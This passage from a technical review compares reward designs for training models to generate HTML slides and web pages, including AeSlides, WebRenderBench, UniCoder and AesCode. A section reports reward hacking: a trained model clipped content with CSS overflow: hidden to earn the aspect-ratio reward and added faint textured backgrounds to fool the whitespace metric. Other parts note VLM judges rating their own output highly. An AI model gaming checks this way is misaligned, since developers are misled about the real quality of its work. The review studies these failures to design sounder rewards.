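| Program metrics, added up | 75% | 0.032 | 0.087 | 1.07 | 3.44 |
| Program metrics, normalized separately | 85% | 0.033 | 0.072 | 1.11 | 3.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, for comparison | 32% | 0.034 | 0.097 | 1.32 | 3.44 |

We can't tell from the metric columns which reward is better, because two of the models were trained on those same metrics. The human score, which is independent of the training metrics, rose by 0.25 points with the best program reward and by 0.04 with the screenshot reward. Raters agreed reasonably well (an intraclass correlation of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect), and the best model's lead over the screenshot-trained model was statistically significant. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not quite significant in the stricter of two tests (p = 0.067).

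The source of the reward accounts for less than half of the 0.21-point gap between the two kinds of training. When the metrics were added up, the model scored 3.44, which is 0.08 more than with the screenshot reward. The other 0.13 came from normalizing each metric separately, which is impossible with a single overall score. A VLM that scored the four faults separately might have closed some of the gap, but Pan and colleagues don't report training on such a reward.

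When GPT-5-mini based its reward only on the HTML, training improved the aspect ratio a good deal but made collisions and imbalance worse than before training. Rewards based only on the screenshot improved the aspect ratio less but reduced collisions. A slide's dimensions often appear in its code, while an overlap usually becomes apparent only after layout. This gives some reason to expect a judge with both the HTML and the screenshot to do better than a judge with only one, although Pan and colleagues didn't test a VLM with both.

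Ties are another likely reason for the weak result with screenshots. In about 30% of groups, GPT-5-mini gave all eight slides the same score, so those groups provided no training signal. With the separately normalized metrics, this happened in 0.14% of groups. GPT-5-mini's average score was already 4.65 out of 5 before training, which left little room to give better slides higher scores.

GPT-5.2 had similar trouble as an evaluator, with scores that had a rank correlation of only about 0.22 with human scores. It gave its own slides the highest average score of any model, 4.15, while people gave them the lowest, 3.08.

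These VLMs are older than the commercial judges that Sun and colleagues tested, so the comparison may understate what a VLM reward could achieve in late 2026. But Deng and colleagues found that even Qwen3.8-Max usually gave a damaged page the same overall score as the original, so newer judges could still produce many ties.

Pan and colleagues also tried visual feedback without training. DeepPresenter, an open slide-generation system, has a VLM inspect each slide and request revisions for up to ten rounds. Using it with GLM-4.7-Flash and a small VLM lowered the human score from 3.31 to 3.11. In about 70% of cases, the VLM accepted the slide in the first round despite obvious layout faults.

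### Giving each metric its own scale

The separate normalization comes from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which points out that GRPO loses information when trainers add several rewards together before normalizing. Suppose each group has two rollouts, scored by two pass-or-fail rewards. In one group, the first rollout fails both tests and the second passes one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another, the first fails both and the second passes both, so the totals are 0 and 2. After GRPO normalizes the totals using the sample standard deviation, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 in both groups.

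GDPO normalizes each reward within the group and only then adds the results. The advantages are still ±0.71 in the first group but become ±1.41 in the second. GDPO then rescales the sums across all prompts in the batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

With continuous rewards, the one that varies most within a group dominates the sum, and Pan and colleagues work out by how much. After GRPO's normalization, the weight of reward k is its standard deviation in the group divided by that of the total. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this is approximately

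w_k = σ_k / √(σ_1² + … + σ_K²)

Suppose the aspect-ratio scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the other three rewards have 0.1 each. The aspect ratio then gets a weight of 0.87 and each of the others gets 0.29, whereas all four count equally with GDPO. In simulations with four rewards and eight rollouts, one reward dominated when its standard deviation was three times as large as the others'.

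Like any such rescaling, this can make trivial differences count as much as large ones, but the risk is smaller than with a VLM's scores because a program that measures the same slide twice should get the same number. Pan and colleagues also limit this risk by reshaping the whitespace, collision and imbalance metrics before normalization. Any value better than one threshold becomes 1, any value worse than another becomes 0, and a smooth curve connects the two. If all eight slides in a group score 1 on a metric, that metric has no influence on the group.

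Both the reshaping and GDPO helped. Without the reshaping, the collision score ended at 0.136, slightly worse than before training. Without GDPO, the share of slides close to 16:9 fell from 85% to 75%, although imbalance was slightly better. So GDPO seems to spread the improvement more evenly across metrics rather than improve every one.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and programming, where it did better than GRPO. AesCode later used GDPO for web pages. Liu and colleagues also found that giving a reward a low weight may not stop a model from optimizing it if it is much easier to earn than another reward. To address this, they count the easier reward only when the harder one has passed a threshold. AeSlides has one condition of this kind, which gives no reward to a slide that fails to render.

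Pan and colleagues also removed the metrics from the reward one at a time. When its own reward was removed, the collision score rose from 0.126 before training to 0.200, whitespace from 0.059 to 0.093, and imbalance from 1.55 to 2.29. In each of these cases, training on the other three metrics made the model worse on the one left out. One plausible reason is that the easiest way to fit content into 720 px is to push elements closer together, until some of them overlap. Properties that none of the four metrics covers, such as fonts and colours, could get worse in the same way, and Pan and colleagues occasionally saw faults in these after training.

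### How the model exploited the metrics

During training, the model learned to raise two of its scores without improving the slides. It raised the aspect-ratio score with the CSS properties min-height and overflow: hidden. Suppose a slide has 900 px of content. If the model puts it in a box 720 px high with overflow: hidden, the page measures 720 px and earns the full aspect-ratio reward, but the bottom 180 px of content is cut off. Comparing the box's scrollHeight and clientHeight would reveal the clipping, but the metric measures only the height of the page. With min-height, the model can stretch a slide that has too little content to the right height.

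Pan and colleagues fixed this by deleting such properties from the slide's CSS before measuring its height. The 900 px slide then measures 900 px and gets a reward of 0.05. But the program now measures a page that no user sees. If a designer uses `overflow: hidden` to crop a decorative circle that runs off the bottom of the slide, the page will measure too tall. If the test against human labels also used the altered pages, this may be one reason an exact measurement of height had a ROC-AUC of only 0.77.

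The second trick was to fill empty areas with textured backgrounds or background images. Thin stripes alternating between brightness 244 and 250 have a standard deviation of 3, above the limit of 2.5. A person would hardly notice the stripes, but the program would count the whole area as content. Pan and colleagues removed background images before measuring and blurred the screenshot slightly, which averages out fine stripes.

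AeSlides favors changing the measurement over penalizing the tricks. With penalties, the model quickly stopped using any design that risked an error, and its slides became less varied. ReLook's model similarly learned to avoid a penalty by requesting fewer comments.

Designs also became uniform when the researchers removed the KL term. This optional part of GRPO penalises KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. Without the penalty, the scores were almost perfect. The share of slides close to 16:9 rose to 95%, whitespace fell below 0.01, and imbalance fell from 1.11 to 0.24. But the model had abandoned most of its earlier designs and used a few safe templates for everything. The four metrics can't detect this because they score each slide separately, and a centred template scores well every time. This version has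 no human ratings, so the evidence for the collapse is a drop in the randomness of the model's output and the researchers' own examples.

Training on a VLM's scores can also lead to reward hacking. GPT-5-mini, which supplied the training scores for the screenshot-trained model, gave that model 4.75 and the model trained on the summed metrics 4.73. People and GPT-5.2 ranked the two in the opposite order. This is weak evidence of hacking because the difference is small and GPT-5-mini scored the model trained with GDPO higher than both, at 4.77. Pan and colleagues make the stronger point that hacking is harder to fix when the reward comes from a VLM. They could identify and remove the CSS property that had caused the program's error, but there is no comparable way to find out which feature of an image has raised a VLM's score.

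### Later rewards built on the same metrics

Dong (2026), in *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Visual Feedback*, uses boxes to trace a fault to the code that caused it. The system records which statement produced each visible element and computes the IoU between the element's box and the faulty region. Training then gives extra weight to that statement:

w = 1 + (α − 1) × IoU

With α = 3, a statement whose element coincides with the faulty region counts three times as much as ordinary code, and one with an IoU of 0.5 counts twice as much. The slides in this system come from Python code rather than HTML. For web pages, the boxes come from getBoundingClientRect. The four AeSlides metrics serve as both reward and test, so improvements in them are again weak evidence that people would prefer the slides.

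*Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026), published in October by researchers at Peking University and Alibaba, extends the approach from single slides to whole presentations in HTML. Its reward is the unweighted average of five metrics, each between 0 and 1. Four correspond to those of AeSlides, and the fifth is font readability, which is based on the font size in each text's computed style. Text between 14 and 52 px gets full credit, text between 12 and 14 px gets half, and text smaller than 12 px is penalized further unless it is in a footnote.

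The main change is that the collision metric compares rectangles around individual lines of text instead of boxes around whole elements. A three-word heading may be 300 px wide, but its element usually spans the full width of the slide. An icon at the far right would overlap the element's box but not the text, so comparing element boxes would report a false collision. Using the line rectangles from Range.getClientRects() avoids this error. The metric still uses element boxes for images, charts and icons.

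Two rectangles collide if neither element contains the other in the DOM and they overlap by at least 10 square px and 10% of the smaller rectangle. A rectangle less than 8 px from the edge of the slide also counts as an error. Each error lowers the score by 0.5, so a slide with two errors gets zero for this metric. Two photographs that overlap by 6.7%, like the two cards, would pass. But a two-line caption that lies entirely over a photograph would count as two collisions, one for each line, unless the caption is inside the photograph's element. Unlike AeSlides, the published rule doesn't exempt badges and labels. Text-line rectangles therefore remove errors caused by the empty parts of boxes, but they don't help to recognise intentional overlaps.

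Results from the training stage before reinforcement learning suggest that this matters. In that stage, the researchers trained versions of Qwen3.6-27B on slides from different teacher models. The version trained on slides from Qwen3.8-Max scored 71% for visual design from a VLM judge on PresentBench, a slide benchmark, and 0.51 for avoiding collisions. The version trained on slides from GLM-5.2 scored only 62% for visual design but 0.76 for avoiding collisions. Either the VLM missed real collisions, or the rule penalized layered designs that looked good. The published scores don't show which, and the researchers don't report testing each metric against human labels.

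The aspect-ratio metric may also be easy to satisfy. One of the prompts for the teacher models told them to make every slide 1,280 by 720 px with `overflow: hidden`, and the researchers don't mention removing that property before measurement. But clipped text should still count against a slide, because it keeps its rectangles and the collision metric counts lines beyond the edge as errors. On PresentBench, the aspect-ratio score was already 0.98 or 0.99 before training, so it could hardly distinguish rollouts there, even though it makes up a fifth of the reward.

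Reinforcement learning raised the total of the five metrics on PresentBench from 4.14 to 4.20 for Qwen3.6-27B and from 4.16 to 4.36 for the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In the human comparison, which is again more informative, three annotators judged presentations from before and after this stage without knowing which was which, with 150 cases per model. They preferred the later version's visual quality in 77% of comparisons for the smaller model and 82% for the larger one, and its overall quality in 67% and 72%. The researchers didn't train a comparison model on VLM scores, so these results support rewards from measurements but don't show that they are better than rewards from a judge.

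In the October study, removing the KL penalty usually raised the totals on PresentBench and never reduced them, and the researchers concluded that the penalty mainly holds the model back. This is consistent with AeSlides, where scores also rose without the penalty but the output became less varied. The October study doesn't report a measure of variety, and its annotators compared two presentations at a time, so they might not have noticed if presentations on different subjects looked alike. Its penalty was also much weaker, with a coefficient of 0.001 compared with 0.1 in AeSlides, so removing it was a smaller change.

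## WebRenderBench: scoring layout and computed styles against a target page

A program that measures a slide can't reliably tell whether an overlap is a mistake, because it has no record of the designer's intent. This is much less of a problem when the task is to reproduce an existing page from a screenshot, because the judge can open the original in a browser and measure that too. If two cards overlap by 20 px in the original, they should overlap by 20 px in the copy. *WebRenderBench*, published in October 2025, computes a score from such comparisons, and its training system, ALISA, uses that score as a reward.

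The test set contains 22,500 homepages of real companies. Even the simplest group of pages averages 447 HTML tags, compared with about 20 in Web2Code, an earlier synthetic dataset. The model receives a screenshot of the full page and writes HTML, CSS and JavaScript to reproduce it.

### Matching elements when the code differs

The WebRenderBench program renders the generated page and the target page, then pairs their visible elements without comparing tags, class names or nesting, because pages that look the same can have very different code. A menu, for example, might be written as a list of links or as a row of generic boxes. In pages collected from the web, build tools have also often replaced readable class names with meaningless ones.

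For an element with text, the program looks for an element with similar text on the target page. It measures similarity by the longest common subsequence, the longest series of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. A similarity above 0.80 counts as a match. If several elements qualify, as with five "Read more" buttons, the program takes the one with the closest position and size. It matches elements without text, such as photographs, by position and size alone, and leaves them unmatched if the smallest size difference is more than 10 px.

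Each element also has a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of elements that line up with it and have the same tag and class. Ten identical menu links therefore have the same total weight as one logo. The program compares class names only within a page, so even meaningless names show which items belong to the same list.

### Scores for position, alignment and style

The first of three scores, called RDA, measures position. For a matched pair in a window of width W and height H, it is

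RDA = w × (1 − |Δx| / (W/2)) × (1 − |Δy| / (H/2))

where w is the weight, and Δx and Δy are the differences between the left edges and the top edges. Neither bracket can fall below zero. The pair also gets zero if the element has moved from one side of the page's vertical or horizontal centre line to the other.

The second score, GDA, measures alignment. The program draws six lines through each element, along its four edges and two centre lines, and counts the elements that touch any of them. An element scores its full weight if the count is the same on both pages, and zero otherwise.

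SDA, the third score, compares computed styles, including text colour, background colour, font size and corner radius, and averages the results for these properties.

This example has three elements in a window of 1,920 by 1,080 px. We assume that each element has a weight of 1, the page score is the average over the target's elements, and a style property scores 1 if it is equal on both pages and 0 if not. The heading has the wrong text colour, and the button has the wrong background colour and corner radius.

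| Element (size in px) | Left, top in target | Left, top in copy | Position | Alignment | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading (600 × 60) | 160, 120 | 160, 174 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.75 |
| "Log in" link (40 × 20) | 970, 40 | 910, 40 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| "Start free trial" button (200 × 48) | 160, 400 | 256, 454 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Page score | | | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The button is 96 px too far right and 54 px too low, so its position score is (1 − 96/960) × (1 − 54/540) = 0.81. The link has moved 60 px, but it scores 0 because it crossed the centre line at x = 960. Without that rule, it would score 0.94. The heading loses its alignment point because the button no longer starts at the heading's left edge. The button keeps its alignment point because the lines through it still cross the heading.

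ALISA's reward gives position the most weight:

R = 0.6 × RDA + 0.2 × GDA + 0.2 × SDA

For the example, this is 0.6 × 0.57 + 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.63.

### What training on the score achieved

The researchers used this reward with GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on 4,000 pages, with three rollouts per page. They also tried two simpler methods on the same kind of data, fine-tuning directly on the original code and GRPO with a reward for overlap between the generated and original code (Jaccard similarity).

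The table gives results for the simplest test pages, which have fewer than 50 elements, counting repeated items once. The three automatic scores are out of 100. Three front-end developers also rated pages from some of the models on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Model | Position | Alignment | Style | Human layout | Human style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B before training | 8 | 27 | 22 | 4.22 | 4.52 |
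| Fine-tuned on original code | 4 | 12 | 12 | – | – |
| GRPO, code overlap | 16 | 43 | 39 | – | – |
| GRPO, style score only | 16 | 43 | 42 | 4.53 | 4.33 |
| GRPO, position score only | 27 | 52 | 42 | – | – |
| GRPO, all three scores (ALISA) | 33 | 60 | 53 | 5.60 | 5.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for comparison | 17 | 44 | 43 | 4.78 | 5.03 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison | 29 | 49 | 50 | – | – |

Training on the original code made the model worse, while a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the measured reward beat GPT-4.1-mini on all three scores. But on harder pages, those with more than 50 distinct elements, even the 7-billion-parameter version beat GPT-4.1-mini only on alignment, and no model's position score exceeded 14.

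The human ratings, which weren't part of the reward, also improved. The developers rated ALISA's layouts 1.38 points higher than those of the untrained model and its styles 0.61 points higher. ALISA was only slightly ahead of the 72-billion-parameter model in style.

*WebRenderBench* doesn't report how closely its scores agree with the ratings, but the published averages for the six rated models allow a rough check. The rank correlation between the ratings and the scores on the simplest pages is 0.94 for layout (using the position score) and 0.71 for style. With the scores on pages of 50 to 100 distinct elements, it is 0.71 for layout and 0.66 for style. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion.

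Training on the style score alone nearly doubled it, from 22 to 42, but the developers' style rating fell slightly. Training on position alone also raised the style score to 42.

The likely explanation is that the style score mostly reflects how many elements match. In the untrained model's pages, fewer than a quarter of the elements matched anything in the target. If unmatched elements count as zero, a style score of 22 means the matched ones already had mostly correct styles, though this is approximate because elements have different weights. Training for position roughly doubled the share of matched elements, which would raise the style score even if no colour or font improved. Averaging the style score over matched elements only would show whether styles had improved, and the share of matches could be used to measure how complete the page was.

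### Two other ways to compare elements

Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *ScreenCoder*, also train a model to reproduce screenshots, but their reward uses blocks of content. It is a weighted sum of three terms:

block = area of matched blocks / combined area of all blocks on both pages

text = 2 × shared characters / total characters in both texts

position = 1 − max(|Δx|, |Δy|)

Here Δx and Δy are the distances between the centres of two matched blocks, as fractions of the page's width and height. In the three-element example, the button's centre moves by 5% in each direction, so its position term is 0.95. The link moves by 3% and scores 0.97, because crossing the centre line carries no penalty. Small differences in position therefore produce small differences in reward, which suits GRPO better than a sudden drop to zero. The block term accounts for both missing and invented blocks,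 since both enlarge the area in the denominator.

For evaluation, Jiang and colleagues use optical character recognition (OCR) to read blocks of text from the two screenshots, so differences in DOM structure don't affect the comparison. However, OCR can misread or merge lines of text that the browser could have supplied exactly.

The trained model did better than the original Qwen2.5-VL on all five test metrics, with position rising from 0.69 to 0.83 and block match from 0.71 to 0.73. But the researchers fine-tuned the model on pages from their own generation system before applying the rewards, and they give no separate result for the reward stage. Three of the five test metrics also resemble the rewards. The gains are therefore weak evidence of how well the rewards work.

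A reward can also come from the code without any rendering. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Visual-to-Code Generation via Symbolic Rewards and Reference-Guided Code Optimization*, have a small language model read the generated code and the target's code and list the attributes of each. Their system, UniCoder, then calculates the share of the target's attributes that also appear in the copy:

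attribute reward = generated attributes found in the target / attributes in the target

Suppose the target has five texts and three colours, and the copy has six of these eight. The reward is 6/8 = 0.75. If the copy also has four invented prices, the reward is still 0.75, because the formula measures recall and ignores extra attributes. The method's description also mentions tags and styles, but the published instruction to the small model covers only texts and colours, so two product names could swap places without lowering the reward.

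UniCoder combines this attribute reward with one for code that renders and another for image similarity. It measures image similarity with CLIP, a model that turns similar images into similar lists of numbers. Without the attribute reward, the position score on Design2Code, a benchmark of real web pages, fell from 0.925 to 0.875, and the colour score fell from 0.908 to 0.870. On a second set of pages, the position score fell from 0.755 to 0.685. The other scores changed much less.

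It is odd that position gained most, since the attribute list has no positions in it. Better text could lead to better matches and so to better position scores, but the text score on Design2Code rose by only 0.003. The cause may be an indirect effect of training or variation between runs. Either way, the result shows that the reward was useful in this experiment, but not that it works by checking layout. (Zheng and colleagues also describe ScreenCoder's reward as a pixel-by-pixel error, which contradicts the formulas in *ScreenCoder*, although the two teams overlap.)

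Having the target's code also helps with training. When even the best of 16 rollouts scores below a threshold, UniCoder replaces the worst with the target code, so the group has at least one good answer and still provides a training signal. Without this step, the position score on Design2Code was 0.895.

### What elements and layout add to image similarity

Image similarity is an easy-to-compute alternative to this matching, but it can remain high despite serious errors. In Zheng and colleagues' examples, CLIP gave a similarity of 0.91 for a chart with wrong axis labels and 0.94 for a web page with wrong prices and product names.

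The results in *WebRenderBench* show the same insensitivity on a larger scale. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, CLIP similarity fell only from 75 on pages with up to 200 distinct elements to 73 on those with more than 400, while the position score fell from 17 on the simplest pages to under 2 on the most complex ones. The position score probably exaggerates the decline, because failed matches lower it, but the copies did get worse and CLIP similarity barely changed.

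*WebUIBench* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether finer comparisons bring a score closer to human judgment. One of the three parts of its score is the CLIP similarity between the screenshots. Another pairs elements by their text, choosing the best overall set of pairs, and compares their wording, text colour and background colour.

For the third part, layout, the program gets the position and size of every element from the browser and sketches the page with each element as a plain block, coloured by type. A vision model then compares the sketches of the two pages. This comparison excludes text, photographs and styling, and it doesn't require matching elements between the pages.

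Three front-end experts ranked the pages that five models produced for 100 tasks. The full score had an average correlation of 0.83 with their rankings, while CLIP alone had 0.77. Removing the element part lowered the correlation to 0.76, and removing the layout part lowered it to a published average of 0.77, although the three experts' figures average 0.79.

Adding only the layout sketch to CLIP didn't help, and adding only the element comparison helped little or not at all. The improvement came from adding both. Lin and colleagues call the improvement significant, but it is small, and they report no test or margin of error. For scale, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking of five lowers Spearman's correlation from 1 to 0.9. The task was also fairly easy for CLIP, because the models ranged from GPT-4o to one with 3 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues didn't test ranking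 eight attempts by the same model, where the pages differ mainly in details. CLIP would probably do worse at that, and the finer comparisons might then add more.

### How a wrong match spreads

Every score that compares paired elements depends on pairing them correctly. Suppose the copy in the three-element example labels its button "Try it free" instead of "Start free trial". The texts are too different to match, so the button counts as missing. The position score falls from 0.57 to 0.30, alignment from 0.67 to 0.33 and style from 0.75 to 0.58, and the reward drops from 0.63 to 0.36. The wrong wording should lower the reward somewhat, but the button's position and colours are no worse than before.

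For elements without text, a small error in size can also reduce the reward to zero, as if the model had left the element out. If a photograph is 300 px wide in the target and 315 px wide in the copy, the difference exceeds the 10 px limit and the photograph may not be matched. A photograph 400 px wide would also get zero, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to move from 400 px towards 315 px.

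A wrong match can also raise the score. Suppose three "Read more" buttons stand at heights of 400, 700 and 1,000 px in the target, and the whole column is 200 px too low in the copy. The copy's first button is at 600 px, closer to the target's second button than to its first, so the program measures an error of 100 px instead of 200. If the first button is blue and the others are grey, the program also reports a colour error, even though the button's colour is correct.

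The matching rule ignores tags and nesting, but differences in DOM structure can still cause errors. If the target has two sentences in one element and the copy puts each in its own element, each may be too different from the original to count as a match. The alignment score is even more sensitive to structure because it requires equal element counts. An extra container around a group of cards can change the count without changing what a user sees, at least if the program treats the container as a visible element.

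Better matching would reduce these errors. The program could match all elements jointly, as in WebUIBench, use the order of the surrounding text to tell identical buttons apart, and give partial credit for uncertain matches. *WebVibe* (2026) uses a VLM instead of measured boxes to compare the copy with the reference block by block. Half of its reward comes from this comparison and half from tests of the page's functions, and pages that fail to render get zero. A VLM can ignore harmless changes in structure, but it may also miss a misplaced button.

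### Equal styles that look different

Even with perfect matching, computed styles describe an element's own settings rather than its final appearance. Many elements have a transparent background, so a caption on a white panel and one on a black panel can have the same computed background colour. If the text is dark grey in both, their computed colours match, but a user can read only the caption on the white panel. A parent element with 50% opacity makes its contents paler without changing their computed text colour, and a gradient or photograph can hide the background colour completely.

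The computed font family lists the fonts the page requests, not the one the browser uses, so a substitute font can change how a heading looks without changing its computed style.

Elements can also look the same when their computed styles differ. A white card and a transparent card look the same on a white page, but their computed background colours differ. A corner radius of 20 px and one of 50% both turn a 40 px square into a circle. A strict comparison of styles would deduct points in both cases. Comparing screenshot colours within the boxes of each matched pair would catch most of the colour errors, but it would still need the browser's measurements to find the boxes.

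### When there is more than one right page

An exact comparison makes sense only if the user wants an exact copy. Suppose a user asks for a product page with a photograph and a description side by side. The target has the photograph on the left, and the model puts it on the right. The model's page fits the request as well as the target does, but if all the elements change sides while keeping their sizes, styles and alignment, every position score is zero and the page scores at most 0.4.

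The target page may also have faults. WebRenderBench cleaned its data by using a 7-billion-parameter VLM to find pages with overlapping elements or large blank areas. Some faulty pages probably remained, judging by how small open models did in *ScreenProof*. If a heading covers a photograph by mistake in the target, copies that repeat the mistake earn a higher reward.

A close match at one window size doesn't guarantee a usable page. A model could give every element fixed coordinates for a window 1,920 px wide and earn a high reward, but the page would be too wide for a phone. The model is prompted to use flexible layout methods in complex layouts, but the three scores don't measure whether it does. Rendering both pages at several widths would lower the reward for this shortcut, provided the target page adapts to those widths.

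Most requests to a code-writing model don't include a finished page to copy. A generated image can serve as the target, but it shows only one possible design, so AesCode uses its reference image loosely.

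## AesCode: program checks and a visual rubric as separate rewards

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AesCode*, trained models to write slides, posters, dashboards and other infographics in HTML. The model receives a prompt that lists the required text, charts and tables, along with a picture of a finished design, which the image generator GPT-Image-2 draws from the same prompt. Image generators compose attractive pages but often misspell words and get numbers wrong. The model should therefore take its content from the prompt and only its layout and style from the picture. (AesCode is a separate project from AesCoder, which Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, trained on a dataset called AesCode-358K.)

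The reward has seven channels. Six are programmatic checks of whatever can be read from the code, the DOM, the pixels or OCR output. In the seventh, a VLM answers yes-or-no questions about the rendered page.

| Channel | Evidence from the generated page | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Browser errors, screenshot | None |
| Text | Text in the HTML, text boxes | Required strings |
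| Boundary | Element boxes | Requested canvas |
| Table and chart | HTML tables, chart data | Required data |
| Semantic layout | Text boxes from OCR | Reference picture |
| Whitespace | Pixels | Reference picture |
| Visual Graph Rubric | Screenshot, read by a VLM | Questions based on the prompt and reference picture |

### The design graph

Gao and colleagues divide the properties using a design graph of the target page. Its nodes are single elements, such as headings and charts, or containers, such as cards and panels. Each node has attributes for content, position and appearance. Edges record relations between nodes, such as containment, alignment, order or a connecting arrow. Three or more interchangeable elements become one node with a count, so four identical cards lead to one question about their arrangement instead of four about whether each card exists.

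The graph lists each property separately, so different judges can check different properties. For example, a program can compare the numbers in a chart with the required ones, while the VLM judges whether an arrow visibly connects two cards.

The implementation is less unified than this description suggests, because its checks use different sources. GPT-5.4-mini writes each prompt from a human-made design and lists the exact strings and data the page must contain. The text check and the table and chart check use this list. GPT-5.5 later extracts a graph from the prompt and the reference picture, but only the VLM's questions use this graph. The layout and whitespace checks use the reference picture directly.

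### What the six checks calculate

The execution check gives zero to empty or blank pages and to pages that take more than 15 seconds to render. For other pages, the score is exp(−0.4N), where N is the number of uncaught JavaScript errors. One error gives 0.67 and two give 0.45.

The text check searches the HTML for each required string, so OCR errors can't affect it. A string that is present earns

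credit = (area of the union of the text boxes / sum of their areas) × mean share of the boxes inside the canvas

Suppose two text boxes, each 10,000 square px, overlap by 2,000 square px. Their union is 18,000 and the sum of their areas is 20,000, so the factor is 18,000 / 20,000 = 0.9. If only 80% of their area is inside the canvas, the credit falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

This overlap factor compares text only with other text, so it doesn't penalize a caption on a photograph. The AeSlides collision metric of Pan and colleagues compares many kinds of boxes and needs a list of exceptions. But if an opaque panel covers a heading, AesCode's text check still gives full credit, because the heading's text stays in the HTML and its box keeps its size.

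The boundary score is the average of two terms:

containment = area of overflowing elements inside the canvas / total area of overflowing elements

shape = exp(−2.5 × |r − r₀| / r₀)

Here r is the page's aspect ratio and r₀ is the requested one. An element counts as overflowing if it extends more than 8 px past the canvas horizontally or 24 px vertically. One dashboard from the larger trained model had two panels that started at y = 535 and were each 410 px high, on a canvas 720 px high, so only 185 px of each panel fitted. If nothing else overflowed and the aspect ratio matched the requested one, containment was 185/410 = 0.45 and the boundary score was 0.73.

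The containment term counts only elements that extend past the canvas, so adding a second fault can raise the score. A 100 by 100 px price tag that is half outside the canvas scores 0.5. If the page also has a 1,200 by 410 px panel that sticks out by 30 px at the bottom, the score rises to 0.92. Gao and colleagues don't report that their models exploited this.

The table and chart check compares rows and data series with the required ones. Charts must use ECharts, a JavaScript library that keeps the data readable in the browser. When the prompt requires a chart type, the data counts for 60% of the chart's score and the type for 40%, so a line chart with the right numbers earns 0.6 if the prompt asked for bars. The program then multiplies the score by the share of the chart or table inside the canvas.

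Semantic layout measures whether text appears in roughly the same place as in the reference picture. OCR finds blocks of text in both images. For each reference block, the program considers the generated blocks whose text similarity is at least 0.3 and takes the nearest one. If d is the distance between the centres of the two blocks as a fraction of the canvas, then

proximity = exp(−d² / (2 × 0.15²))

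layout = mean proximity × (0.9 + 0.1 × share of reference blocks matched)

A distance of 0.15 gives a proximity of 0.61, and 0.30 gives 0.14. Missing text has little effect here. A page with only half of the reference's blocks, all in the right places, still scores 0.95.

The program uses the generated page's DOM boxes only when OCR boxes are unavailable, probably because the reference is a picture with no DOM, so only OCR can measure both in the same way. DOM boxes could also be misleading, since a heading's element is often wider than its text. For example, a heading's text might be centred at 150 px on a slide 1,280 px wide, while its full-width element is centred at 640 px. Comparing the reference's OCR box with the element's box would then give a proximity of 0.04, even though the heading is in exactly the right place.

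The low similarity threshold tolerates misspellings in the reference picture, but it also allows wrong matches. If "$9" and "$29" trade places on two pricing cards, each reference price can match the wrong price in the right position without a penalty. The text check tests only whether both strings are present, and the VLM's questions deliberately exclude the content of the text. None of the seven channels would reliably detect the swap.

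For whitespace, the program marks which parts of each screenshot have content and summarizes them in two grids, one of 12 by 8 cells and one of 24 by 16. The score is the average cosine similarity between the generated page's grids and the reference's, where 1 means the same distribution of content. This measure is lenient. If each cell counts as either full or empty, a page that fills every cell still has a similarity of 0.71 to a reference that fills half of them.

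### The questions for the VLM

GPT-5.5 writes 12 to 19 questions for each training prompt, 14 on average, and ties almost all of them to elements of the graph. For example, a question might be whether six cards form a grid of three columns and two rows, or whether dotted lines connect the labels to a product. During training, GPT-5.5 also answers the questions, and is given only the generated page, not the reference picture. The score is the share of questions the page passes.

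The last two questions, which are the same for every page, are whether all major elements are free of unintended overlap and whether all content is complete and unclipped. AesCode therefore leaves most collisions to the VLM, which can assess whether an overlap looks deliberate. The results from *ScreenProof* and AeSlides suggest that it may miss some. Each question also makes up only about 7% of the channel's score, so a page can have an unreadable title and still pass most of its rubric. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026) describes a remedy in another system, Vision2Code, which caps the total score when the most heavily weighted category scores poorly.

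AesCode uses the same model to write the questions and answer them. GPT-5.5 also wrote the demonstration pages from which the models first learned the task. In *PrismaCoder*, Sun, Gong and colleagues (2026) use different models to write and answer the questions so that the judge doesn't repeat the question writer's biases. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that some judges overrated their own answers on a medical benchmark even when they followed a rubric, though the bias was lower for more verifiable criteria. AesCode's questions are fairly concrete, which should limit this bias but may not remove it.

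### Training and results

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, first on 3,000 demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning on 7,408 prompts, using eight rollouts for each prompt. They used GDPO, Liu and colleagues' method for normalizing each reward separately, and averaged the channels that applied to the page.

The test set has 300 other prompts. Its Rule score is the average of the text, boundary, and table and chart checks. Its Visual score comes from a separate checklist of yes-or-no questions about content, layout and style, with an average of 36 questions per prompt. These questions come from the prompt alone, so a page doesn't have to resemble the reference picture to pass them. Overall is the average of Rule and Visual. All the models in this table received the reference picture.

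| Model | Text | Boundary | Table and chart | Rule | Visual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.07 | 70.99 | 42.35 | 59.14 | 44.72 | 51.93 |
| AesCode-8B | 94.06 | 88.36 | 87.79 | 90.07 | 75.80 | 82.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 71.19 | 79.61 | 50.77 | 67.19 | 55.02 | 61.10 |
| AesCode-32B | 95.34 | 97.27 | 90.37 | 94.33 | 77.44 | 85.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.45 | 84.43 | 73.75 | 83.55 | 77.23 | 80.39 |
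| GPT-5.5 | 89.22 | 86.85 | 81.35 | 85.80 | 76.76 | 81.28 |

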